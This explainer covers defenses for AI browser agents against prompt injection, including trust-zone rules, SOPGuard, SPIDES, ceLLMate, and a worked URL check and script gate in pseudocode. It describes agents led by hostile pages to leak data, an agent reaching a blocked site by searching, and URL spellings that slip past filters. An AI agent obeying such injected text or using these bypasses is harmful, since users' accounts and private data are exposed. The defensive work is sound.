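Most repairs to these products closed one attack route at a time. Researchers have also proposed general limits on browser agents, assuming that hostile text will sometimes take over the model. These limits work in the browser, in the program around the model or on the website, and most don't depend on the model detecting the attack.

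Some proposals check the agent's clicks and typing, and others check the requests that the browser sends. This difference largely determines whether a proposal still works when the agent can run scripts in the page's context.

### Four kinds of trust-zone violation

Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and published an account in January 2026, leaving the products unnamed because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. It divides such a browser into four trust zones: the chat context (the agent's conversation and local state), the outside servers that run the model, each website origin, and the rest of the internet. It also names four ways data can wrongly cross between zones.

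| Violation | Where the data moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the chat context | The agent reads a hostile page |
| CTX_IN | From a website into the chat context | The agent reads the user's inbox |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat context into a website | The agent logs the user in to an account that the attacker controls |
| CTX_OUT | From the chat context to the internet | The agent opens an address that contains private text |

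The violations do more harm together. Injection alone can make the agent repeat a false claim. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the conversation. If it can read logged-in sites as well, the attacker can also obtain the user's data from those sites.

Even a list of allowed domains may not stop an agent from sending data out. In one test, Wikipedia was on the list, and the agent tried to open a made-up Wikipedia subdomain whose name contained the stolen data. The data leaked when the browser looked up the name over an unencrypted connection. A list of exact hostnames would have stopped this if the check ran before the lookup.

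As an immediate measure, Trail of Bits advises developers to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or storage. The agent then can't read or change anything in the user's accounts, but this also makes it much less useful. Users can log in again inside the separate browser, but that restores some of the risk. Developers could also replace broad tools with ones that each handle a single service, such as Gmail, although they might need dozens.

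Its longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the chat context. The program keeps a list of the origins whose content the agent has read:

- If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only there.
- If it contains several, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

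This rule would prevent most data theft between sites, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops. It would still allow attacks within one site. Trail of Bits used a hostile direct message to take data from an Instagram account, and notes that the agent could have sent the data back through Instagram's own chat. The post reports no test of the rule.

### SOPGuard: asking before data moves between sites

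Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, propose a milder rule that asks the user instead of forbidding the transfer. They added their system, SOPGuard, to the open-source browser BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text and labels it with the page's origin.
2. When the model produces new text, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used and gives the new text their labels.
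3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, the user must approve the typing.

The second step makes SOPGuard rely on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. SOPGuard could avoid this step by giving new text the labels of every site the agent has visited, but this would cause many false alarms.

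The assumed attacker owns the page where the agent will type, or can post on it, and can test attacks on the agent without knowing its internal design. The researchers' benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of private page, such as a bank account or an inbox, with five kinds of destination, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent first completes a task on the private page, then visits the destination, where it reads a hostile request for what it saw on the private page.

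With GPT-5.4 and hand-written attacks, unmodified BrowserOS leaked the data in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of pages. Comet and ChatGPT Atlas also leaked data, although the researchers tried each pair only three times in those browsers. Even without an attacker, when a page displayed another site in a frame and the user asked the agent to summarize the whole page in a text box, BrowserOS copied the framed site's data every time.

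SOPGuard reduced both kinds of leak to zero on the benchmark. Average task scores on four tests changed by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tasks took about 2% to 6% longer. The researchers also wrote attacks meant to corrupt the labels. In a sample of 100 cases, those a program refined over many attempts succeeded slightly more often than ordinary attacks. Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist. They warn that weaker models label text less accurately and that the extra model calls cost money.

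### SPIDES: labels on parts of a page

A single site can contain both private and public text. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard with a direct message on a social network containing an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs because the data stayed on one origin, so SOPGuard never required approval. In a harmless task that moved a product name between two shopping sites, SOPGuard required approval in every run.

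SPIDES, published in October 2026, uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them wherever the data goes:

1. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust. Those operators mark parts of their pages as trusted or untrusted and specify who may read the private parts.
2. The program around the model replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders. On a shop's page, the model might see the price but not a customer's review or the user's saved card.
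3. If the task requires the hidden text, the main model can ask a second model, which has no tools, to process it. The answer also stays behind a placeholder. Alternatively, the main model can reveal the text, which changes the label on its whole context.
4. Before each command, the program checks the labels. If the command breaks a rule, the user has to approve it.

The context's label has two parts, an integrity value *I* and a set of permitted readers *R*. At the start, *I* is "trusted" and *R* includes everyone. When the model reveals untrusted text, *I* becomes "untrusted" for the rest of the task. When it reveals text that only the readers in *R′* may see, *R* becomes *R* ∩ *R′*, so readers can be removed but not added.

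SPIDES uses two conditions. In a *trusted action*, neither the context nor the command's inputs contain untrusted text. In a *permitted flow*, the target origin may read everything in the context and every placeholder in the inputs.

| Command | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Reading a page, listing tabs | Nothing |
| Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site | A trusted action |
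| The same commands on an untrusted site, or filling in a form on any site without submitting it | A trusted action or a permitted flow |
| Running a script | SPIDES always blocks it |

Under SPIDES, an agent that reveals a saved card number meant only for the user and the shop may still type it into another site, provided no untrusted text has influenced the agent. If the agent then reveals a customer's review, which is untrusted, it needs approval to type the number into the other site or to press "Buy" in the shop. SPIDES therefore guards against attackers more than against the model's own mistakes, and its rules could allow the framed-page leak that SOPGuard caught.

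The researchers tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 websites with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate an extreme attacker, in 50 of the attacks the test replaced the main model's next commands with the attacker's once hostile instructions reached it. The success rates therefore measure the barriers around the model and can't be compared with Anthropic's figures for how often its models resist attacks.

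The table combines the paper's separate figures for different kinds of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard | Attacks that succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
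| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |

With SPIDES, the first three models' task completion rates fell by between 5 and 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES, partly because it hid passwords and phishing messages from the model. Without it, the provider's safety filters blocked some runs in which the model could see such text.

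These completion rates assume an ideal user who approves every harmless request and recognizes every unsafe one. SPIDES prompted the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 times for SOPGuard, so approval fatigue could be a problem. The model calls cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice as much as with no defense.

MicroNet also shows that attackers can mislead an agent with false data even when hostile instructions are hidden. An earlier defense, UCM, hides untrusted text but lets a second model return short answers from it, such as a number, without a label. UCM blocked every attack that relied on instructions. In the six scenarios where the attacker instead supplied false data for the agent to act on, 43% to 63% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

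The main practical obstacle is that site operators must label their pages and keep the labels correct. Zverev and colleagues compare this work to providing the accessibility information that many sites already include. If a label is wrong, or the user trusts a dishonest operator, SPIDES may fail to protect the data. An XSS flaw in a trusted site could also let an attacker change the labels. SPIDES can't always distinguish between two recipients on the same site, and it works with text outlines of pages, not screenshots.

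### ceLLMate: rules on outgoing requests

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the HTTP request that follows an agent's click, because clicking the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. In an early experiment, the researchers blocked an agent from opening Hacker News with its navigation command, but the agent reached the site by searching for it and clicking the result.

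The system, ceLLMate, works as follows:

1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists its security-relevant requests and what each one does. GitLab's, for example, would identify the request that adds an SSH key, which gives its holder access to the user's code.
2. The site or another trusted party writes policies for these actions, such as allowing an order below a certain price.
3. A model chooses the smallest set of policies that the task requires, and the user confirms the choice.
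4. A browser extension intercepts each request and refuses those that the chosen policies don't allow, including requests to unrelated sites.

The model in the third step receives only the user's request and the available policies, so hostile web text can't add permissions the way Zenity's email did when it led Claude in Chrome to put Google Drive in its plan.

ceLLMate's threat model assumes an attacker who can write on parts of a trusted site or control another site. The agent can't change browser settings, read local files or use developer tools. To simulate an agent fully under the attacker's control, the researchers wrote 12 automation programs that attempted actions such as deleting a GitLab project or adding the attacker's SSH key. The user's tasks were only to comment on an issue or upvote it, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

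The paper doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks the agent would fail to complete. The closest evidence is a test on 209 tasks, in which three models chose the correct policies in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of site. Some mistakes gave the agent too many permissions, and others left out one that it needed. On shopping tasks with values such as a spending limit, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. In a separate speed test, the extension made a series of page loads take 7% to 15% longer.

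Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can misuse a permitted action. If the agent is allowed to comment on GitLab issues, ceLLMate doesn't check whether a comment contains stolen data. It also doesn't inspect WebSocket messages. If a sitemap leaves out an action, ceLLMate adds no protection for it. The system rejects vague requests such as "purchase a coffee maker", which doesn't name a shop.

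### A check at the receiving website

A website can also check a request when it arrives. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) studied attacks that persuade an agent to grant a stranger access to the user's account, or to register an address that will receive the account's billing events. The attacker controlled only the text on a separate page that the agent read. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorize access, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval page still succeeded.

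Before the agent starts, Hossen's defense gives the website an exact list of what the task authorizes. For an access request, the list names the application, the account and the extent of the access. With this defense, the website rejected the agent's request in all 70 attack runs and accepted it in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

The agents behaved no better with this check and still sent the hostile requests. The list is hard to produce because somebody has to translate the user's words into exact values and give them to each website. The experiment also covered only two kinds of action on a test server.

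### What a script can get around

A script can skip the commands that some of these systems check:

```
click or typing  ->  check on commands  ->  check on requests  ->  website
agent's script   ------------------------>  check on requests  ->  website
```

In the second row, the agent has a script command that the first check doesn't cover. The script can fill in a form, press its button or send the request directly.

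| Proposal | What it controls | Does it hold if the agent can run scripts? |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' separate browser | Access to the user's logins | Yes, for accounts the user hasn't logged in to there |
| Trail of Bits' extended same-origin rule | Where the agent may send requests | Only if the browser also checks requests from scripts |
| SOPGuard | Typing | No |
| SPIDES | Each browser command | No, so SPIDES blocks scripts |
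| ceLLMate | HTTP requests | Partly, though the researchers did not test it |
| Hossen's check | Requests that reach the website | Yes, for the actions it covers |

Trail of Bits warns that any tool that changes page content may be able to send data out, though it doesn't discuss page-context scripts separately. The separate browser it proposes still needs limits on network access, because a script running in that browser might reach services on the user's machine, as in AutoJack.

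Wang and colleagues don't address scripts that the agent runs. SOPGuard checks commands such as `fill` and `type_at`, which a script doesn't need. Also checking the command that runs scripts would help if the model had copied private text into the script, but not if the script collected the text from an inbox and sent it out directly. That text would never pass through the model, so it would have no label to compare.

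Zverev and colleagues block both of Playwright MCP's script tools because SPIDES can't determine what a script will do before it runs. In one part of their evaluation, script calls required approval instead, and a user who approved one would take on the risks of reviewing code. SPIDES doesn't control a website's own scripts, so if a permitted click starts one, SPIDES relies on the site's operator and the browser's ordinary protections. Its rule for opening pages depends on the target's origin. A javascript URL has no host from which to determine an origin, so a developer should refuse such URLs before applying the rule.

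In principle, ceLLMate offers more protection, because its extension can refuse a forbidden request whether a click or a script caused it. But Meng and colleagues assume that the agent has no developer tools, and their 12 attack programs automated the browser rather than running code inside a page. A script could weaken some of the policies. The example spending limit for Amazon uses the order total shown on the page, which a script could change before the extension reads it. A script could also use WebSockets, or repeat a permitted action many times unless the policy limits repetition.

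The result also depends on where the interception happens. OpenClaw's interception, for example, misses redirects and service workers. Meng and colleagues consider enforcement in the browser's own code the strongest option, but it requires a modified browser or the browser maker's help.

### WebMCP: typed tools in place of some scripts

Agents sometimes use scripts because a website's controls, such as a date picker with dozens of tiny buttons, are awkward for them. WebMCP lets a website offer the agent a function for the job instead. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes it as a proposed web standard with two interfaces, one for defining tools in JavaScript and another for turning HTML forms into tools.

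*Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes how a site registers each tool with a name, a description and a schema that defines its inputs. The agent supplies the inputs, and the site's own JavaScript performs the action. For example, a shop could offer an `add_to_cart` tool that accepts a product number.

If the agent has these tools but no script command, an attacker can choose among the site's functions but can't add new code. The attacker can still make the agent buy the wrong product or put private text in a message. A tool that accepts a URL also needs a scheme check, as the flaw in A2UI showed.

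*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) argues for specialized tools with limits set in code instead of general browsing that relies on the model's judgment. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent.

Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that websites add hints to their tools: `untrustedContentHint` for output that contains other people's text, `consequentialHint` for actions such as transferring money, and `readOnlyHint` for tools that change nothing. These hints help with honest sites, but a hostile site can label a purchase as read-only. agent-browser therefore doesn't let a site's hints override the user's permissions or the program's confirmation rules.

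WebMCP doesn't by itself stop browser agents from running scripts. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Chrome's reminder that extensions with access to a site can run their own JavaScript there even without WebMCP. A developer who adopts typed tools still has to disable or restrict the script command.

For now, few agents can rely on WebMCP alone. freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026) described it in September as experimental, with a Chrome trial running from version 149 to 156. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, states that it is not on track to become an official web standard. Meng and colleagues expect websites to adopt such interfaces slowly, since most took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Their own sitemaps and SPIDES's labels face the same problem because both require work from each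 site, whereas SOPGuard does not require it.

### Classifiers and checking models

In its June 2026 advice to agent developers, Chrome for Developers recommends two kinds of check similar to those in Claude in Chrome. First, if a classifier finds hostile instructions in a tool's output, the program should return an error instead of passing the text to the agent. Second, a model that Chrome calls a critic should compare each planned tool call with the user's request, usually without seeing the untrusted text that might mislead it.

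Both can help with an agent that runs scripts, but the critic's task is harder when a command reveals little about what it will do. A call to `add_to_cart` with a product number is easy to compare with a shopping request. A click at a pair of coordinates reveals very little, and a script can load its harmful code from another server. Typed tools therefore limit what the agent can do and also make a critic more useful.

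Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on SOPBench's hostile pages and on harmless pages from the real web, and none had both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of the harmless ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe, an earlier detector from Perplexity, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages. If the program returns an error whenever a detector flags a page, each false alarm blocks content the agent may need.

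Chrome for Developers also suggests marking untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. A developer can put tags around the text, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can insert a fake one in the text. Encoding the text in Base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, prevents this but uses about a third more tokens. The model still has to decode and read the text, so it may follow any instructions in it.

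Chrome for Developers cautions that nobody can guarantee safety inside a model, and this applies to a critic too, because a critic is also a language model. Chrome recommends restricting sites and asking the user to confirm actions. It also recommends a fixed limit on the size of tool output, because longer untrusted text gives an attacker more room.

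## A worked URL check and script gate

A developer can build a URL check and a script gate in ordinary code, without waiting for websites to publish labels or sitemaps. In the example below, an agent shops for its user at `shop.example`, and the operator has allowed only that host and its subdomains.

### The URL check

```
check_url(text):
    url = parse(text)                         # by the browser's own rules
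    if parsing fails: refuse
    if serialize(url) is "about:blank": allow
    if url.scheme is not http or https: refuse
    if url has a username or password: refuse
    if host_allowed(url.host) is false: refuse
    addresses = look_up(url.host)
    if the lookup fails or any address is not public: refuse
    allow serialize(url)                      # open this text, not the original

host_allowed(host):
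    for each entry in the operator's list:
        if host equals entry or ends with "." + entry: return true
    return false
```

Parsing splits a URL into its parts, and serializing writes them back out in a standard form. Browsers follow WHATWG's *URL* standard, whose parser accepts many odd spellings. It removes spaces and control characters from both ends of the text, and tabs and line breaks from anywhere in it. It also converts the scheme to lower case and, in web addresses, treats a backslash as a slash. A check that searches the original text for forbidden words can miss URLs spelled in any of these ways.

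The check therefore needs a parser that follows the same rules as the browser. Open WebUI, a self-hosted AI platform, used one Python library to check a URL and another to fetch it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-8W7Q-Q5JP-JVGX* (2026), the two libraries parsed addresses differently when they contained a backslash followed by an @ sign. The first library found a harmless public host after the @ sign, while the second connected to a private host before the backslash. JavaScript's built-in `URL` class follows the standard. Opening the serialized URL also helps, because two programs are less likely to parse its regular form differently.

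Calling a parser isn't enough if the code then splits the result by hand. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026) shows that browser-use called a parser in the domain check that treated a username as the host. But the check took the field that combines the username, password, host and port, and split it at the first colon. The parser's separate hostname field would have given the correct host. The check above reads the parsed host and also refuses any URL with a username or password, which a shopping agent has no reason to open.

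The scheme rule blocks file, data, javascript and blob URLs, as well as wrappers such as `view-source:`, which got past Comet's first patch. If an agent has to open a blob URL, for example to read a receipt generated by a shop's page, the developer can add an exception that checks the origin of the page that created the blob the same way as any other origin. WHATWG defines how to find that origin.

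### Comparing hosts and addresses

A hostname consists of labels separated by dots, and a comparison has to respect those boundaries. Open WebUI's filter compared the ends of strings instead. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3603* (2026) describes the results:

- A rule to block a host had no effect once the URL had a path, because the text then ended with the path.
- A rule to allow `company.com` refused a real page on `api.company.com` and accepted an attacker's page whose path ended in `company.com`.
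- In another part of the program, a rule for `corp.com` covered `evilcorp.com` too, and a rule for `10.0.0.1` covered `110.0.0.1`.

Version 0.10.0 compares the parsed host in the same two ways as `host_allowed` does, and an entry that is an IP address matches only that address.

Allowing subdomains lets an agent leak data through their names, as one did with a made-up subdomain in the Trail of Bits test with Wikipedia. The lookup in `check_url` would leak data the same way. An operator who knows which hosts the task needs should list them exactly and drop the subdomain rule.

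The code should remove any dot at the end of a hostname before comparing it with a list. WHATWG treats `example.com` and `example.com.` as different hosts, although both names usually lead to the same server. A URL with the extra dot would therefore get past a rule that blocks `example.com`. With an allowlist, the worst result is that the agent can't open a legitimate page.

WHATWG recommends using origins for security decisions, so an exception for a test website on the developer's own machine should include the port, as in `http://localhost:3000`.

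The address step covers names on the list that lead to private addresses. Open WebUI also had trouble with this step, because it used a library to check for private addresses that did not support the check for IPv6 (the newer, longer kind of address). GCVE's *GHSA-4V7R-F4W8-8972* (2026) explains that the library returned an error, which the program treated as "not private", so every IPv6 address passed. Private IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 form also passed, as did several reserved ranges that the developers had not listed. Accepting only addresses reachable on the public internet, and refusing whenever the test returns an error, is safer.

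The lookup can't prevent DNS rebinding by itself, as a comment in Open WebUI's code admits.

### Eleven URLs and three checks

The table compares `check_url` with two simpler checks. The prefix check accepts text that begins with `https://shop.example`. The blocklist refuses text that begins with `file:` or `javascript:`, or that contains `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`. In one sample, "[tab]" stands for a tab character.

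| URL | Prefix check | Blocklist | `check_url` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://shop.example/cart` | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| `https://shop.example.other.example/` | Opens | Opens | Refused: a subdomain of `other.example` |
| `https://shop.example@other.example/` | Opens | Opens | Refused: contains a username |
| `https://other.example\@shop.example/` | Refused | Opens | Refused: the host is `other.example` |
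| `http://0x7f.1/` | Refused | Opens | Refused: the host is `127.0.0.1` |
| `file:///home/ana/notes.txt` | Refused | Refused | Refused: the scheme is `file` |
| `fi[tab]le:///home/ana/notes.txt` | Refused | Opens | Refused: the scheme is `file` |
| `view-source:file:///home/ana/notes.txt` | Refused | Opens | Refused: the scheme is `view-source` |
| `about:blank` | Refused | Opens | Opens |
| `https://test.shop.example/`, a name that stands for `10.0.0.5` | Refused | Opens | Refused: the address is private |
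| `https://shop.example/out?to=https://other.example/`, which redirects | Opens | Opens | Opens, so a later check has to catch the redirect |

Most of these samples target known mistakes, so the table doesn't show how often each check would fail in practice. But an attacker can also choose URLs that target those mistakes. The blocklist catches only one of the forbidden samples. The prefix check does better, and adding a slash to the end of the prefix would fix the second and third rows. It would still refuse the blank page and the shop's legitimate subdomains, and it can't tell which address a hostname resolves to.

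Although the `0x7f.1` sample doesn't look like an IP address, a browser opens it as `127.0.0.1`. The standard accepts hexadecimal numbers and lets the last number fill the remaining bytes of the address. Developers can also rerun the samples as tests whenever the parser or the browser changes.

### Checking again while the agent works

The tool has to call `check_url` again when a page redirects, when an action may have changed the page, and when a new tab opens, as OpenClaw's repairs showed.

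```
act(command, tab):
    check_url(tab.url)
    intercept page loads in all tabs, and check each one
    carry out the command
    check_url for this tab and any tab that the command opened

read(tab):
    check_url(tab.url)
    return the page's content
```

If a check fails, the tool closes the tab or loads a blank page, and gives the model an error instead of the content.

In Playwright, a developer can attach the interception to a single page or to the whole browser context, which includes tabs opened later. New tabs need the context-wide interception because, according to Playwright's documentation, the popup event fires only after a new tab's first request has received a response. An interception added at that point is too late to check that request.

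The interceptor should also compare parsed URLs. Browsers rewrite URLs, for example by adding a slash after the host, so a comparison with the original text can fail without any error. For this reason, *NavigationRequestInterceptor* in the web-scraping library Crawlee identifies a page load by its role in the tab. According to Crawlee's documentation, the later steps of a redirect bypass Playwright's interception, so `act` also checks the final URL.

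### The same rule in a network proxy

A proxy carries the browser's requests to other servers, so it can refuse a request before the forbidden server receives it. It handles each step of a redirect separately, and it also handles the WebSockets and background requests that page interception can miss. It also addresses DNS rebinding. According to Chromium's *Proxy support in Chrome*, an HTTP proxy always looks up the hostname on Chrome's behalf, so it can look up the name once, check the address and connect to that same address.

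The operator starts the browser with two options:

```
--proxy-server="http://127.0.0.1:8080"
--proxy-bypass-list="<-loopback>"
```

Without the second option, Chrome skips the proxy for `localhost`, addresses that start with 127, and addresses that start with 169.254, which include the usual cloud metadata address. The proxy would then miss many of the requests that are most important to refuse. Chromium warns that sending `localhost` requests to a proxy is also risky, because browsers trust pages from `localhost` more than other unencrypted pages and a dishonest proxy could exploit this. Here the operator controls the proxy, which refuses these requests.

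The option has no effect if a configuration script chooses the proxy. The operator should also leave out the fallback `direct://`, which lets the browser connect without the proxy whenever the proxy is down. A firewall can block all browser traffic that doesn't go through the proxy.

The proxy can't replace `check_url`, because opening a local file sends nothing over the network. On https connections it can read the hostname but not the path or the content, so it can't stop an agent from sending private text to an allowed site.

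### One checkpoint for scripts

The script gate has two functions. One runs code that the tool's developers wrote in advance, and the other runs code that arrives in a command.

```
run_function(name, data, tab):
    check_url(tab.url)
    f = the tool's own function with that name, or refuse
    if data does not fit f's declared inputs: refuse
    return the result of f(data) in tab

run_code(code, tab):
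    if operator_settings.scripts is "off": refuse       # the default
    document = the exact document open in tab
    check_url(document.url)
    if operator_settings.scripts is "ask":
        show the user the full code and document.origin
        if the user declines or does not answer in time: refuse
    run code once in that document, or fail if it has gone
```

Every command that accepts code has to call `run_code`. Developers can easily miss one, as PinchTab's wait command shows. Searching a program for the word "evaluate" won't find them all, because Playwright's page interface also runs code through `waitForFunction`, `$eval` and `$$eval`. A command that adds a script to future pages or replaces a page's HTML needs the same gate. The URL check already refuses javascript URLs passed to the open command.

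Some commands give access to the same data without running a script. Since version 1.61, Playwright has offered direct access to a page's local storage. An operator who turns off scripts to protect access tokens stored there also has to block such commands.

The model cannot change `operator_settings` through a tool call, unlike wmux's override. An agent with a terminal might still edit the settings file. The operator can prevent this by running the browser tool under a separate operating-system account and denying the agent's account write access to the file.

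### Fixed functions in place of free code

Agents often run scripts for routine jobs, such as reading a long table. The tool's developers can write a function for each common job, so that the model supplies only data:

```
read_table(number, max_rows):
    table = the page's table with that number, or fail
    return the text of its first max_rows rows
```

A hijacked model can ask for the wrong table, but it can't make `read_table` send a request or press a button.

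Chrome's extension API works similarly. Chrome for Developers' *chrome.scripting* explains that an extension can run a file from its own package or a function in its own code, but can't run a string as JavaScript. It can pass arguments to a function only as plain data such as text, numbers and lists. An extension that also uses CDP can still run strings with `Runtime.evaluate`, so its developers need the gate there.

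The function must not run its data as code. Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts* gives the example of an extension that takes an element's name from the page and pastes it into a line of JavaScript. A hostile page can contain a name that ends the intended command and starts another. A function that can set any attribute of an element to any value is similarly risky, because some attributes hold scripts. Narrow functions are therefore safer than flexible ones.

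### Approving free code

Some jobs need code that nobody wrote in advance. Approval for one script on the shop's site should not cover a different script, or the same script on a webmail site, so `run_code` ties each approval to the code's full text and the document's origin. Each approval can be used only once.

The page can change while the user is reading the code, but CDP can prevent the script from then running on the wrong page. *Class EvaluateCommandSettings*, a reference page for the browser-testing library Selenium, lists a `uniqueContextId` option that identifies one environment for running scripts. If the tab has moved to a page with a different environment, the command should fail. Extensions can get the same protection by specifying a document's identifier instead of a tab.

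Approving the exact code is a weak protection if that code can load more code, as in Zenity's attack through a package host. The proxy limits imports to allowed hosts, but many sites load their own scripts from public hosts where anyone can publish a package. If the operator has allowed such a host to make the shop work, an approved script can load an attacker's package from it. The interceptor should therefore refuse new script files from the time the approved code starts until the page closes. A time limit on the code is not enough, because a script can set a timer that runs later.

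A script can also run text as code with `eval`. Many sites forbid this in their content security policy, but the CDP command bypasses the ban by default. The developer can restore the ban by setting `allowUnsafeEvalBlockedByCSP` to false, though this has no effect on sites that don't forbid `eval`.

Another CDP option, `throwOnSideEffect`, stops code if the browser cannot rule out side effects. With it, the tool could ask for approval less often when code only reads the page. Such code can still return a secret token to the model, so the tool should require approval on logged-in sites.

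For that reason, the last part of the gate is a browser profile without logins. If a harmful script gets through every check, it has no logged-in account to use. When a task needs an account, the user can log in to that one site and delete the profile afterwards.

### What an isolated environment separates

Chrome normally runs an extension's scripts in an isolated world, a JavaScript environment separate from the page's own. In an example from Chrome for Developers, a page and an extension each define a variable called `greeting` and attach a name to the same button. Neither script changes the other's values, so when someone clicks the button, the page displays a greeting to Bob in English and the extension displays one to Roberto in Spanish.

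This separation improves security because the page can't replace the functions that the agent's script relies on, and the script can't read a token that the page keeps in an ordinary variable. Chrome also forbids extension scripts in an isolated world to use `eval` or load outside scripts. If an extension runs its script in the page's own environment, the page's policy applies instead. A developer who creates an isolated environment through CDP should test whether outside scripts can load there.

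But the two environments share the page. An isolated script can read every message on the screen, fill in a form, change its destination and submit it. It can also read the site's local storage, and the browser attaches the user's login cookies to requests the script sends to the site. The isolated environment is a good place to run the fixed functions, since a hostile page can't tamper with their code, but it does little to contain hostile code on a webmail page.

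### Whether the gate matters if the agent can click and type

An agent with no script command can still do harm by opening an email, reading a sign-in code, sharing a document or sending a message. The attack on Comet needed no script command.

| | Clicking and typing | Page-context script |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The model usually has to produce each step | Many steps run without the model |
| Visibility | The page shows most actions, and the log names a button or a field | The screen may not change, and the log contains code |
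| Access to tokens | Only what the page displays | Local storage, hidden form tokens and the page's variables |
| Requests per call | Those that the site sends in response to one action | Any number, to any server that the browser may contact |

The difference is largest when an attacker wants a lot of data. Suppose a mailbox holds 200 messages, and the agent needs one command to open each message and another to read it. At five seconds per command, copying them all takes 400 commands and about 33 minutes, while a script can request all 200 in one call.

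Each command also gives a check a chance to stop the attack. If a check caught only 1% of harmful commands, and the results were independent, all 400 would pass about 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰). Real results are not independent, because wording that misleads a checking model once will often mislead it again, but a script still gives the check only one chance instead of 400.

For a single valuable action, the objection is mostly right. Stealing one sign-in code takes a few clicks, and a gate on scripts barely slows it down. The gate still makes checks on clicks and typing more useful, because a script could bypass them. It should therefore be combined with confirmation for actions such as sending, sharing and paying. Turning scripts off but letting the agent click anything prevents bulk theft and hidden actions, but not most account takeovers.

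### What remains possible, and what becomes harder

With scripts off and the URL check in place, a hijacked agent can still:

- misuse any button on an allowed site, including those that buy, delete or share
- copy text that it has read on one allowed site into another
- put private text in the address of a page on an allowed site
- act on false information, such as an invented price

The pages' own scripts also keep running, so a hostile page can attack local programs, as in AutoJack, unless the proxy or the browser blocks its requests.

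Blocking scripts also hinders some legitimate work. Many sites load only the rows of a table that fit on the screen, so an agent that can't run scripts has to scroll and read repeatedly, and may miss rows. Filling in the same form for 40 products takes hundreds of commands instead of one. Programmers are affected most, because an agent looking for a bug often needs to inspect the page's variables or try a change.

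Fixed functions can recover part of this. A function that scrolls through a table and collects the rows handles the first problem, and one that waits until a table has a given number of rows replaces a common use of script conditions. For debugging, the operator can turn scripts on in a separate profile that has no logins and can open only the test site's exact origin. A hostile comment on the test site could still make the agent run a script there, but the script could access little except test data.
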